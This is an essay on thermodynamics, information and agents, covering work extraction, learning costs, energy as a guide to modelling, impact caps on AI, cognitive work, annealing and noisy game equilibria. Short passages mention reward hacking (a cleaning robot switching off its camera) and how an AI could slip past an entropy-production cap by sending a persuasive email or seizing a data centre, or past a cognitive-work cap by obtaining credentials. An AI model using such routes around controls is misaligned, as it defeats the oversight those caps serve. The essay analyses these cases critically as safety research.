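An agent that keeps tidying will run out of blank memory and of things it already knows. After that, it has to release heat.

How much memory the robot needs depends on the pattern in its records. If a child leaves the toy in the same place a thousand times, the robot only needs to store "place 3, a thousand times". Ebtekar and Hutter account for such patterns with algorithmic entropy, which, for states of equal physical size, is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the state. They argue that algorithmic entropy determines how much work an agent can extract from an individual state, regardless of what anyone believes about it, while ordinary entropy gives only the average over a known probability distribution.

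The length depends on which computer runs the program. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that, even between implausibly different computers, the difference stays below 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. This limit is negligible for a steam engine, but it equals about 10¹¹ bits, so it doesn't rule out differences that would matter for a 10-bit choice.

### Earning energy by predicting and forgetting

An agent can also use information to gain energy. In Szilard's engine, a demon that knows where a molecule is can use that knowledge to extract work. Fiderer and colleagues extend this to an agent that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and observes the result.

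In their percept–action model, the agent and its environment pass a small physical system back and forth, such as a particle that can sit in one of two wells, labelled 0 and 1. In each round, the agent puts the particle in a state (its action) and hands it over. The environment returns a particle in some state (the percept), which may depend on present and past actions. If the agent can predict the percept, it can extract work by letting the particle's state become random, which draws heat from the room. The most it can extract per round, in units of $kT \ln 2$, is the long-run average of

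$$H(A_t \mid M_t) - H(S_t \mid M_t)$$

Here $H(A_t \mid M_t)$ is the entropy of the action given the agent's memory, and $H(S_t \mid M_t)$ is the entropy of the percept given that memory. The agent does best when its percepts are predictable from its memory and its actions are not. The *work capacity* of an environment is the highest average that any agent with a finite memory can reach or approach in it. With two symbols, it lies between 0 and 1.

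If actions have no effect on later percepts, the agent is in effect reading a tape, and better prediction lets it extract more work. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020) proved in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* that, among agents that waste as little work as possible, the one whose model makes the given data most probable extracts the most work from them. Fiderer and colleagues add that the best agent on a tape must also randomise its actions fully and keep no memory of them.

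Their main example starts as a tape on which a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. In the long run, a third of the symbols are 1s. An agent that remembers the last symbol can predict the next one with certainty after a 1, but no better than chance after a 0. It therefore gains one unit of energy in a third of the rounds, so the work capacity is 1/3 of a unit per round, or about 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. An agent without memory knows only that 0s are twice as common as 1s, and gains 0.08 units per round.

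Fiderer and colleagues then let the agent's actions influence what follows a 0. With influence $r$, action 0 raises the chance of another 0 to $(1+r)/2$, and action 1 lowers it to $(1-r)/2$. They call an agent maximally predictive if its memory holds everything that helps to predict the next percept. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, the best agents they found by numerical search remember only part of this information, and they earn more than the best maximally predictive agents.

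The formula shows why. When $r$ is tiny, a maximally predictive agent must still remember its action after every 0, because the action slightly affects the next percept. In those rounds, which make up two-thirds of the total, its action has no entropy given its memory, while the percept is still almost as random as a coin toss. The agent loses nearly one unit in each of those rounds and gains one unit in each of the others, so it averages about −1/3 per round. An agent that randomises its actions and forgets them still averages 1/3.

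The loss is so large because the definition requires complete prediction, even when the last small improvement in prediction brings almost no benefit. The result is therefore an argument against remembering everything, but not against prediction, since the best agents still predict better than those with no memory.

The conflict between prediction and efficiency is greater in another environment, where action 0 always returns 0 and action 1 returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The work capacity is 0.272. An agent without memory can reach it by choosing at random, with a 71% probability of action 0. Choosing both actions with equal probability yields about 0.19. A maximally predictive agent always remembers its action, so its net work output is zero or negative. Fiderer and colleagues prove that no agent with finite memory can be both maximally predictive and maximally efficient in this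 environment.

An agent that maximises extractable work can have a reason to randomise even if it is fully informed and its choice rule has no temperature. Extractable work depends on entropy, so, unlike expected utility, it is not linear in the policy's probabilities, and a mixture of actions can yield more work than any fixed action.

The agents in the model have no goal except extracting work, and the formula assumes ideal, very slow physical operations, so it is not yet a design rule for machines. The 0.272 units equal about 8 × 10⁻²² joules per round, while a single GPU operation uses about five billion times as much energy.

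### What learning must erase

Learning from data usually means keeping a short summary and discarding the rest, so Landauer's bound applies to it directly. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, work out the bound for one of the simplest cases, fitting a straight line through the origin. The computer loads $n$ data points, calculates the slope, keeps it and clears everything else. The least heat it must release is

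$$kT \ln 2 \,\left(n\,H(\text{one data point}) - H(\text{slope})\right)$$

The slope is a single number, so for large $n$ the energy required grows in proportion to the amount of data. With standard 32-bit numbers and a signal four times as strong as the noise, each data point has about 52 bits of entropy, so a million points require at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The calculation takes about four million arithmetic operations, and a GPU at the efficiency assumed above would use about 100 million times that minimum to perform them.

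About 90% of the minimum energy comes from the precision of the numbers. Their trailing digits are close to random, so the computer can't compress them before erasing them. Storing 8 significant binary digits instead of 24 would cut the minimum by about 60%. A stronger signal would also lower the minimum, because each $y$ value would be easier to predict from its $x$.

More data also brings diminishing returns. The expected squared error on new data is the noise variance times $(n-1)/(n-2)$. Going from 102 points to 1,002 multiplies the minimum heat from erasing the data by about ten but lowers the error by only 0.9%. If energy has a price, the accuracy gained from more data eventually isn't worth the energy needed to erase it.

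The minimum energy a computation needs depends on how much information the computer erases, not on how much arithmetic it does. Using the line to predict therefore requires almost no energy in principle. Multiplying an input by a known slope erases no information, apart from rounding, because dividing the answer by the slope recovers the input.

For learning in general, Takahashi and Hayashi show that a learner that reuses its memory can gain at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits about the structure of its environment per joule at 300 K. This limit is the reciprocal of Landauer's bound. A learner supplied with blank memory can copy in information while releasing hardly any heat, provided it works slowly enough, until that memory runs out. Claims about bits per joule therefore mean little unless they include the energy used to prepare the blank memory.

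Takahashi and Hayashi also estimate a practical figure from two open language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B. The larger model can encode a test text in about 0.45 fewer bits per token, which saves 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure measures something different from the limit, which is more than 10²¹ times higher. Testing on two billion tokens would double the practical figure without any change to the models. Takahashi and Hayashi present it as dependent on such conventions, but it is useful for comparing models on the same test.

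### When a choice temperature is a physical temperature

A physical system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature settles into the distribution that minimises average energy minus temperature times entropy. An agent that maximises decision free energy solves the same mathematical problem with the signs reversed. In an ordinary computer, though, the temperature in the agent's decision rule is unrelated to the physical temperature of the machine.

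D'Ambrosia and colleagues also study an example from model training: linear regression by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the slope using small batches of data. The slope eventually jitters around its best value like a particle in a warm fluid, and they calculate an "effective temperature" for the jitter. It equals the step size times the input variance times the noise variance, divided by twice the batch size. With a step size of 0.01, batches of 10 and variances of 1, it is 0.0005. This temperature falls with smaller steps and doesn't depend on how hot the computer is.

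The two temperatures do meet in hardware that samples by thermal noise. Imagine a particle that heat can jostle between three wells, one for each of the actions A, B and C, worth 10, 9 and 5. An engineer makes each well deeper by $c$ joules for every unit of utility. The particle then spends its time in the wells in exactly the proportions of the Boltzmann rule, with a choice temperature of

$$T_{\text{choice}} = \frac{k\,T_{\text{physical}}}{c}$$

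If $c$ is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the choice temperature at 300 K is 1, and the particle is in A's well 73% of the time. At 330 K the choice temperature rises to 1.1 and A's share falls to 71%. The default policy corresponds physically to how the particle would divide its time if all the wells were equally deep, in which case it spends more time in roomier wells.

Even here, the two temperatures are proportional but not identical. Doubling $c$ halves the choice temperature and raises A's share to 88%, while the room's temperature stays the same.

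In the device, the information cost also corresponds to heat. If the engineer starts with equally deep wells of equal size and deepens them very slowly, the particle's entropy falls by 0.49 nats, which is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policy and the even default. The device releases that amount times $kT$ as heat, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and absorbs the same amount if the engineer slowly restores the wells. The full cycle produces net heat only if the engineer changes the wells faster than in this ideal case, or records which well the particle was in and later erases the record.

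### Does motivation need thermal noise?

Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that only systems whose physical noise is part of their thinking can have desires and values of their own.

Kiefer starts from theories that describe lifelike behaviour as maximising entropy under constraints. On his view, the constraints correspond to what an organism knows. Any machine can store knowledge, but desire has to start movement from within. In a living thing, small random fluctuations build up across scales into decisions, so changes in the physical medium are also changes in belief and motive. A digital computer has to suppress its own fluctuations to work. Its program governs the simulated agent like a law of nature, and Kiefer argues that the agent could never have a motive to change that law. Drawing a program's random numbers from a physical noise source would be only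 a first step towards what he has in mind.

He also thinks this lack of inner motivation explains reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that turns off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess.

With good random numbers, a program running the Boltzmann rule at $T = 1$ chooses A, B and C as often as the particle in the three-well device does, so no record of their choices could show that one has desires and the other does not. Kiefer's claim must therefore rest on what motivation is, and his argument gives little reason to think that motivation depends on the source of the randomness. His explanation of reward hacking has a similar problem. If an engineer assigned "turn off the camera" to the deepest well, thermal noise would carry the particle there most often too. Kiefer also compares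 reward hacking to drug addiction in humans, whose brains have the noise his theory requires.

He accepts that the theory makes even plankton "deeply aligned" with people, because both have the same basic kind of motivation. He also accepts that agreement on particular goals takes more than this. An engineer who built an agent from thermal hardware would still have to decide how deep to make each energy well.

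## Energy as a guide to what an agent should model, and as a limit on what it may do

Landauer's bound is far too small to limit what a real agent can think about. But energy might still help an agent tell which parts of the world are worth modelling. This is the main proposal of tailcalled's *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*.

### How a Bayesian agent drowns in detail

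tailcalled starts from a picture of agents that is common on LessWrong, and breaks it into steps:

1. The world changes over time according to some law, which may be deterministic or random.
2. An agent is a part of the world behind a boundary. It observes and affects the rest only through channels that carry information.
3. From its observations it builds a Bayesian model, favouring the simplest explanation that predicts what it sees.
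4. It uses something like argmax to turn the model into an action.

Energy does not appear explicitly in any of these steps. tailcalled thinks people are comfortable with this because the law in step 1 can include energy if the world has any, and because they picture the brain as a pilot and the body as a machine that happens to need fuel. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued on the forum, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, that a mind has to observe things and do physical work to form accurate beliefs about them. tailcalled complains that such ideas are not central to models of agents.

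The problem arises in step 3. An ideal Bayesian agent would weigh every computable explanation of everything it has seen, which is far too much work for any computer. The practical substitute is a large neural network that captures whatever in one observation helps to predict another. tailcalled sees two faults in this. The network stores a lot of trivial detail, whereas a good map uses one flat colour for a whole forest. It also gives too little weight to large things, because a logarithmic scale is usually the efficient way to encode quantities of very different sizes. On that scale, mistaking 1,000 for 2,000 counts the same as mistaking 10 for 20, although the error is a hundred times as large.

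One commenter took the essay to mean that ideal reasoning is intractable and real agents must approximate. tailcalled replied that everyone agrees on that, and that the dispute is about what makes an approximation good. Most people would use something like KL divergence, which tailcalled thinks is wrong. An example shows why someone might think so. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% and a model puts it at 0.1%. The divergence of the truth from the model is 0.02 bits. A second model is right about the flood but gives a 40% chance that the neighbour's cat will be on the wall tomorrow, when the true chance is 50%. Its divergence is 0.03 bits, so KL divergence ranks it as the worse model.

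### Scratches on a cube

tailcalled's own example is a set of cubes on video. Someone modelling them usually wants to know only how they move and collide, which takes a handful of numbers, but the video also shows every scratch and reflection.

As a made-up example, suppose a wooden cube 5 centimetres wide has 200 scratches. Its position, orientation, velocity and spin take twelve numbers to describe, or 384 bits at 32 bits each. Describing each scratch with five 10-bit numbers takes 10,000 bits, so the scratches account for 96% of the information. If each scratch is 10 millimetres long, 0.1 wide and 0.05 deep, the scratches remove 10 of the cube's 125,000 cubic millimetres, which changes the energy of its motion by less than 0.01%. tailcalled concludes that an agent probably needs a representation that follows a system's energy more closely than the representation that captures the most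 information about the agent's observations would.

A commenter suggested that an agent could learn what matters by stacking the cubes and knocking them over, as children do. tailcalled answered that knocking them over makes new scratches, which a model still has to predict because they show up in later images. tailcalled thinks the agent needs an explicit bias towards large things.

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012) proves that a system driven by a changing signal must dissipate a minimum amount of work proportional to the information it stores about the signal that does not help to predict the signal's next value. Information about the scratches does not add to this minimum, because scratches last and remembering them helps to predict the next image. Even if all 10,000 bits were useless for prediction, the minimum would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per step.

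The example also depends on which kind of energy one counts. Direct sunlight delivers about 2.5 joules per second to one face of the cube, while the cube has 0.04 joules of kinetic energy when it moves at one metre per second. By that comparison, the agent should study the lighting first. tailcalled anticipates this difficulty, saying that light has less energy than the cubes "at least if we count mass-energy", the energy equivalent of their mass. This cube's mass-energy is about 8 × 10¹⁵ joules, but none of it is released when cubes roll on a table.

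Another commenter raised a related objection. People ignore the great deal of energy in the oceans because more than 99% of it is unavailable, but they look for physical free energy and notice it quickly, the commenter argued. tailcalled agreed that free energy is especially important but doubted that rationalists pay it much attention, and added that it is cheap enough, given power outlets and snack cabinets, that it hardly constrains people. That reply weakens the original argument, because it would be odd for an agent to organise its whole picture of the world around a resource that hardly constrains it. Replacing energy with free energy doesn't make the cube example work either. Sunlight is a rich source of free energy, and the wood would release over a million joules if it burned, but neither fact helps predict where the cube will roll.

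The commenters also disputed tailcalled's remark that conservation of energy looks extremely arbitrary from a computational point of view. One replied that it follows from simple properties of the world, and that naive physics simulations gain energy only because rounding errors break those properties. tailcalled answered that the laws must not only stay the same over time but also have the mathematical form of standard mechanics, which does not really cover friction and has no counterpart for politics or nutrition. tailcalled is right about the mathematics. The robot that climbs stairs forever on one battery charge follows the same rules at every moment, yet nothing is conserved in its world. But conservation is weak evidence of importance. Electric charge is also conserved, and measuring it would not help an agent decide what to notice in a room.

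tailcalled raises two further doubts. A network that learns from pictures has no direct access to the energy in them, and nobody has shown that a different training objective would fix this. The picture of an agent as something with purely informational channels may also be wrong from the start, because people learn about force by pushing things and take in energy by eating.

### The causal backbone

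In a follow-up, tailcalled turned the proposal into the *causal backbone conjecture*, a claim about which agents survive. Everything that happens uses limited resources, such as energy, mass, space, time and perhaps money. When two causes push in opposite directions, the one with more resources behind it tends to win. Most of the world's complexity barely affects where resources go, but a few things, such as the sun, large companies and some individuals, affect it enormously. Resource flows sometimes shift abruptly, and agents that depended on the old pattern and cannot adapt decline or die out. The surviving agents should therefore be those that model the large flows and whatever can redirect them.

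The conjecture is an alternative to the idea that a good enough agent must model its whole environment. That idea assumes the agent may face almost any task, so every detail could matter. tailcalled thinks this assumption brings back the problem of information overload, whereas the largest flows affect everyone.

This position is more plausible than the one about cubes, because it concerns the resources an agent depends on rather than the energy of whatever it is looking at. It still seems too strong as an account of survival. tailcalled expects agents to have an incentive to model the top of the backbone, but many animals have survived great upheavals while modelling only their immediate surroundings. The rule that better-resourced causes win is also true "almost by definition", as tailcalled admits, so we can't use it to identify those causes in advance.

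### Passwords and alarms

Signals are a harder test of energy as a guide, because an agent that ranked things by the energy they carry would ignore passwords and smoke alarms. Typing an eight-character password takes roughly a hundredth of a joule, whether or not the password is correct. A smoke alarm emits a few hundredths of a watt of sound, which can be enough to empty a building.

The causal backbone handles these cases better because it includes whatever can redirect a large flow. But the password now matters because of what would happen if someone typed it, not because of its own energy. To predict this effect, an agent needs to understand the lock, the account and the people who want to get in. Energy now only helps the agent decide where to start. It can find the large flows first, then work backwards to the switches. A guard who asks what could empty the vault will get to the password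 sooner than one who catalogues every object in the building.

### What information is worth

Decision theory already has a measure of what deserves attention. The value of information is the expected utility an agent gets if it can observe something before choosing, minus what it gets otherwise:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a EU(a \mid s) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

Without a forecast, the walker takes the umbrella and gets 5. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes it only when rain is coming, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth 2 units, although it contains less than one bit of information. A photograph of the clouds in the next valley may contain a million bits and add nothing to the walker's average.

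An agent that combines Bayesian belief with argmax places no value on bits that could not change its choice, as in the theory of rational inattention, so it doesn't treat every bit alike. tailcalled's criticism is fair to systems that learn by predicting everything they see, but less so to decision theory. The value of information also accounts for passwords and alarms without any special provision, and it can be high for a scratch that matters, such as one a gambler has used to mark a die.

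An agent needs a fairly good model already to calculate the value of information. This value is also hard to calculate piece by piece. If an account locks after five wrong guesses, either half of its eight-character password is nearly worthless alone, but together they open the account. An agent that valued each half separately would ignore both. tailcalled acknowledges that the standard approach could in principle learn how large its effects are and so learn about energy, but says the derivation would be complex and recursive, because it has to value information about what is worth learning. Looking for large resource flows could lead to what the full calculation would find, with less computation.

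Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to define useful information without a utility function supplied from outside. They count the information a system has about its surroundings as meaningful only if the system needs it to keep existing. Their test is to scramble the connection between the system and its surroundings and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air would be in much the same condition an hour later, but a bird that has hidden its winter food would be more likely to die within the year if it were moved to a random forest. By this test, the bird has a lot of meaningful information and the hurricane has almost none, despite the huge flow of energy through it.

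The method can also separate the meaningful bits of information from the rest. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a study in which noise in a forager's senses made no difference to its survival until the noise passed a threshold. Beyond that threshold, more noise steadily lowered survival. The forager could therefore lose some of its information about the environment without becoming less likely to survive.

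*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a worked example close to the scratched cube. An agent sees two random bits, one of which determines the action that keeps it alive, and the other is irrelevant. Djordjevic compares three agents over eight rounds of training, counting the work for each at Landauer's bound, then tests them in 1,000 environments with up to four irrelevant bits.

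| What the agent stores | Bits stored | Useful bits | Work (units of $kT \ln 2$) | Success in varied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The useful bit | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 54% |
| The irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0% |

The first and last agents store the same amount of information and use the same amount of energy. They differ in the column of useful bits, but filling in that column requires first deciding what the agent is supposed to achieve, and Djordjevic accepts that physics alone cannot settle that.

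Energy can re-enter here as the agent's goal. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) measures the value of a computation by how much it improves an agent's viability, which may be its ability to extract free energy from its surroundings. For such an agent, the valuable information would be about the large usable flows and the small signals that control them, much as tailcalled wants. An agent with another goal would need to model different things.

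### A cap on entropy production

A physical quantity such as energy might be a good limit on what an agent does even if it is a poor guide to what the agent should attend to. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem asks how to get a very capable AI to do something modest but extremely difficult, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without strange or disruptive side effects. A list of forbidden side effects is unlikely to work, because a strong optimiser will look for whatever the list leaves out.

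In *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, Stephen Fowler suggests limiting one measurable quantity instead. Let $\sigma_{\text{act}}$ be the predicted rate at which the surrounding region produces entropy if the AI carries out its plan, and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ the rate if it does nothing. The plan is allowed only if

$$|\sigma_{\text{act}} - \sigma_{\text{null}}| \le \delta$$

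Fowler conjectures that economically useful tasks need a much smaller budget $\delta$ than an existential disaster would. A laboratory that turns 100 kilowatts of electricity into heat at 300 K produces about 330 joules per kelvin of entropy each second. A one-gigawatt power station built and used for strawberry research would produce ten thousand times as much. A budget of 1,000 joules per kelvin per second would therefore allow the laboratory and rule out the power station.

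The cap is much weaker against plans that use little energy of their own. An AI could use a few joules to send an email that persuades someone to do something terrible. It could also take over a data centre already running at full power, which would not change the total rate of entropy production. Neither plan is exotic, and both resemble the password example.

Much depends on how large the region is. If it is only the laboratory, harm that the email causes elsewhere doesn't count. If it is the whole planet, the harm counts but is very hard to detect. The Earth produces about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy each second, mostly by absorbing sunlight and radiating heat, and all human energy use contributes only about 7 × 10¹⁰ of that. A 0.1% change in the total, which a slightly cloudier day might cause, is six times as large as the effect of ending all human energy use.

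Because weather is chaotic, small acts change it after a few weeks, so the futures with and without the AI's plan will soon differ by more than the budget, even if the plan is harmless. tailcalled objected that handling chaos is the main difficulty for every measure of impact that compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, and would drop such comparisons and have the AI learn the causal backbone instead.

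Fowler replied that the AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. Averaging over many possible weathers would remove most of the noise, but enforcing a budget of 1,000 across the planet by comparing totals would require estimates accurate to about one part in 400 billion. An AI could instead estimate the difference directly, by working out whether the plan would lead to a war or a blackout, but then it would be relying mainly on its understanding of consequences, and entropy would add little. Fowler also concedes that one can construct environments in which the calculation becomes arbitrarily long and the behaviour arbitrarily bad, and says the same is true of any safety proposal. That seems right about constructed environments, but the problem also arises in everyday cases such as an email.

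Fowler offers the cap as something to use alongside other restrictions, and in that role it could block plans that depend on large-scale construction.

A second use is to monitor the AI's own thinking. Fowler argues that the entropy an agent produces while it searches limits how many steps the search can take, whatever hardware it runs on. If every step erases at least one bit, a chip that draws 400 watts in a warm room can take at most 1.4 × 10²³ steps per second. At the efficiency of current chips, it performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the limit is more than a billion times too high. Fowler acknowledges a gap of many orders of magnitude. Because of this gap, an AI could also become far more capable without producing more entropy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a 2025 analysis, estimates that training efficiency alone could improve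 by five orders of magnitude or more. A computer that avoided erasing its intermediate steps could also escape the limit.

### Cognitive work

In *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet defines cognitive work as a directed change in the world's information that is unlikely to happen by chance. Murfet compares a data centre running AI models, which supplies cognitive work, to a power station, which supplies physical work. He also compares a trained model's weights to a boulder at the top of a hill. Both are harmless where they are, but they are in a very improbable arrangement that took effort to create and can do work when released.

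Murfet sees the danger in concentrated cognitive work. People build thick vessels around nuclear reactors because human bodies cannot stand the conditions inside, and human minds also evolved for a limited range of conditions, including the speed and complexity of their surroundings. Large amounts of cognitive work might create lasting patterns in markets or institutions that people can neither follow nor control, even if no single AI system has bad goals. These patterns could appear suddenly past some threshold, as steam does when water boils. Murfet cites studies of automated trading that found new kinds of market behaviour at speeds too fast for people.

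One commenter objected that physical work is a useful idea because it obeys the laws of thermodynamics, and asked what laws cognitive work obeys. Algorithms can be copied, and a password can unlock a great deal of optimisation. Evolution produced human minds, but it isn't clear where its cognitive work came from. Engineers can also put as much optimisation into training a network on meaningless labels as into training a useful one, and get nothing of value.

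The reply was that the laws are those of information theory. A network trained on meaningless labels is like a power station made of dark matter, which may contain plenty of energy but has no connection to anything people want to move. A useful model does work that people want done. Suppose a student thinks four answers to a chemistry question are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If a model trained on chemistry rules out two of them, 1 bit remains, so the model has done 1 bit of work. The reply came with the caveat that this view has limits and that careless use could reduce it to empty slogans.

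This deals with the meaningless labels but not with copying, because a second copy of a model needs no second training run, whereas a second power station needs its own fuel. The measure also counts one bit the same whether the question comes from a quiz or from an engineer deciding whether to shut down a reactor, and confidently ruling out the correct answer counts as just as much work as ruling out a wrong one. Another commenter suggested a complexity measure that includes a program's running time as well as its length. It would assign a low value to copying and a high value to finding someone's private key, which fits the facts better, but nobody in the discussion worked it out.

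The claim in other replies is that cognitive work is literally physical work, because training lowers the entropy of a model's weights, which requires a minimum amount of energy. The minimum is tiny. Setting every bit of a trillion 16-bit weights takes at least 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which a current chip uses in about 11,000 operations.

Daniel C's account of how an agent can create order in part of the world comes closer to supplying the missing law, because it limits how much order the agent can create with given resources. The limit applies to the number of bits, regardless of their consequences. A thief who knows a 52-bit password can use it to remove at most 52 bits of uncertainty about the lock, whether the lock protects a bicycle or a bank.

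That matters for the most ambitious suggestion in the discussion of Murfet's essay, a commenter's proposal that resembles Fowler's conjecture. The commenter proposed that a catastrophe may require some minimum amount of cognitive work, perhaps far more than useful tasks do, in which case capping an AI's cognitive work between the two amounts would be safe. This is plausible for an AI that had to invent and build everything itself, but people have already done most of the work behind a power grid or a weapons system, and an AI that obtained the right credentials would need to add only a few dozen bits. Murfet suggests that we may be able to infer cognitive work from other measurements, as engineers infer physical work from changes in energy and heat, but has no mathematical model of how to do it.

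## Dynamics that noise creates in search and in games

When an agent knows what every action is worth, raising its choice temperature lowers its average utility. Noise has other effects when one choice influences the next. A random step in a search changes which solutions the program looks at afterwards, and one player's mistakes in a game change what the other players should do.

### Getting out of a local optimum

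Many design problems have far more possible solutions than any computer can compare. Greedy search starts from one solution, tries small changes, and keeps only those that improve it. It stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, even if much better ones exist elsewhere. For example, suppose three solutions in a row are worth 9, 4 and 10, and the search can only step between neighbours. If it starts at the 9, it stays there and never reaches the 10.

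Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, instead used a rule that Metropolis and colleagues had devised to simulate atoms at a steady temperature:

1. Propose a small random change to the current solution.
2. If the result is at least as good, accept it.
3. If it is worse by an amount $d$, accept it with probability exp(−$d$/$T$).
4. Otherwise keep the current solution. Either way, return to the first step.

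To leave the 9, the program has to accept a loss of 5. At $T = 1$ it does so with probability 0.7%, so it needs about 148 tries on average. At $T = 0.5$ it needs about 22,000, because halving the temperature squares the number of tries. Both neighbours of the middle solution are better, so the program goes back to the 9 half the time and needs about twice as many tries to reach the 10.

If $T$ stays fixed, the program eventually divides its time among the solutions in the proportions given by the Boltzmann rule. Suppose one of two neighbouring solutions is worse than the other by $d$. The program always accepts a move to the better one, but accepts a move to the worse one only with probability exp(−$d$/$T$). As long as it is equally likely to propose the move from either solution to the other, moves in the two directions balance when it visits the worse solution exp(−$d$/$T$) times as often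 as the better one, which is the Boltzmann ratio.

The rejection sampler described earlier produces the same proportions but needs a target utility, while the Metropolis rule needs only the difference in utility between two neighbours. But under the Metropolis rule each solution depends on the one before, so the rule can take a very long time to reach those proportions.

### Cooling slowly

Simulated annealing starts a search at a high temperature so that it doesn't get stuck, then lowers the temperature in stages so that it can settle. Metalworkers cool metal the same way to limit defects. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare greedy search to quenching, in which a melt cools so fast that its atoms freeze in disorder.

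They tested the method by dividing an IBM microprocessor with about 5,000 logic gates between two chips. Every signal that crosses between the chips needs a pin on each, so the program searched for a division that used few pins and kept the chips about equal in size. It started at a temperature of 10, where it accepted almost every proposal to move a gate, and then lowered the temperature by 10% at a time, usually after 50,000 accepted moves, until hardly anything changed.

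| Method | Pins per chip |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | about 3,000 |
| Greedy search | about 700 |
| Simulated annealing | 353 and 321 |

Annealing takes many more steps than one greedy run, so the comparison is not quite fair. But several greedy runs all gave between 677 and 730 pins, so a few hundred more runs would probably not have come close to 350.

In a second test, the program arranged 98 chips on a board by swapping their positions. After 250,000 attempted swaps and 12 minutes of computing, it had reduced the estimated wire length by about 10% from the original design. Chips with related functions gathered into groups while the temperature was still fairly high, and the details within the groups settled later. Kirkpatrick and colleagues regard this as an important advantage of annealing, because the program divides the problem into parts without anyone specifying them.

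Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out how slowly the temperature must fall for the chance of being at a best solution to approach 100%. For a temperature of

$$T(t) = \frac{c}{\ln(1+t)}$$

after $t$ steps, $c$ must be at least the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not a best solution. Depth means how much value the search has to give up before it can reach something better. In the example, the 9 has a depth of 5.

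*Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the condition by counting escapes. The program tries to leave the local optimum infinitely many times, and the schedule works only if infinitely many of those attempts succeed. With this schedule, the chance of success at step $t$ is

$$e^{-5/T(t)} = (1+t)^{-5/c}$$

If $c$ is 5, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. If $c$ is any smaller, the sum is finite, and the program may stay at the 9 forever.

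The guarantee has little practical use. With $c = 5$, the temperature takes about 5 × 10²¹ steps to reach 0.1, or more than 160,000 years at a billion steps per second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cooled far too quickly to meet the condition. They argue that large design problems have many solutions nearly as good as the best, so it is not worth searching for the best one.

Annealing ends with the temperature close to zero, so it is an argument for searching with noise but not for acting with noise once the search is over.

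### Players who expect each other's mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In the earlier game of heads or tails, Ann wins 3 for matching Bob on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. Whichever sides they choose, one of them wants to switch, so in the only Nash equilibrium both choose at random, with Ann playing heads half the time and Bob a quarter of the time. Both are then indifferent between heads and tails, so neither has a reason to keep to exactly those probabilities.

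McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best responses with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily by expected payoff and expects the others to do the same. The noise may come from errors or, as in random utility models, from private tastes. If Ann chooses heads with probability $a$ and Bob with probability $b$, and both follow the Boltzmann rule, then

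$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(4b-1)}}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2a)}}$$

Here $4b-1$ is how much more Ann earns on average from heads than from tails, and $1-2a$ is the same difference for Bob. An equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations.

| β | Ann chooses heads | Bob chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 27% |
| Approaching infinity | 50% | 25% |

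Such a pair always exists because Boltzmann responses are continuous. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule taking each pair of probabilities to a pair of probabilities leaves at least one pair unchanged. With a single probability, the rule is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, which must meet the diagonal. Best responses can jump. As Bob's probability of heads passes 1/4, Ann's best response switches from never choosing heads to always choosing it, and a curve with such a jump can skip over the point where the players' choices would be consistent with each other.

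McKelvey and Palfrey also show that equilibria with this kind of noise approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears. If a game has several Nash equilibria, the noisy equilibria do not necessarily approach all of them.

### Two apps and one temperature

Imagine a large group of people who each use one of two messaging apps, A or B. A person earns 1 for using the same app as a randomly chosen other person, and nothing otherwise. If a share $x$ of the group uses A, then A is worth $x$ and B is worth $1-x$. Under the Boltzmann rule, the shares are in equilibrium when

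$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2x-1)}}$$

An even split always satisfies this equation. Other solutions exist only if people respond strongly enough to a small imbalance. Near an even split, one extra percentage point of users raises the response by β/2 points. Up to β = 2, the response is no larger than the imbalance, and the even split is the only equilibrium. Above β = 2, small imbalances grow and two more equilibria appear.

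| β | Share using A in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 50% |
| 2.2 | 25%, 50% or 75% |
| 3 | 7%, 50% or 93% |
| 5 | 0.7%, 50% or 99.3% |

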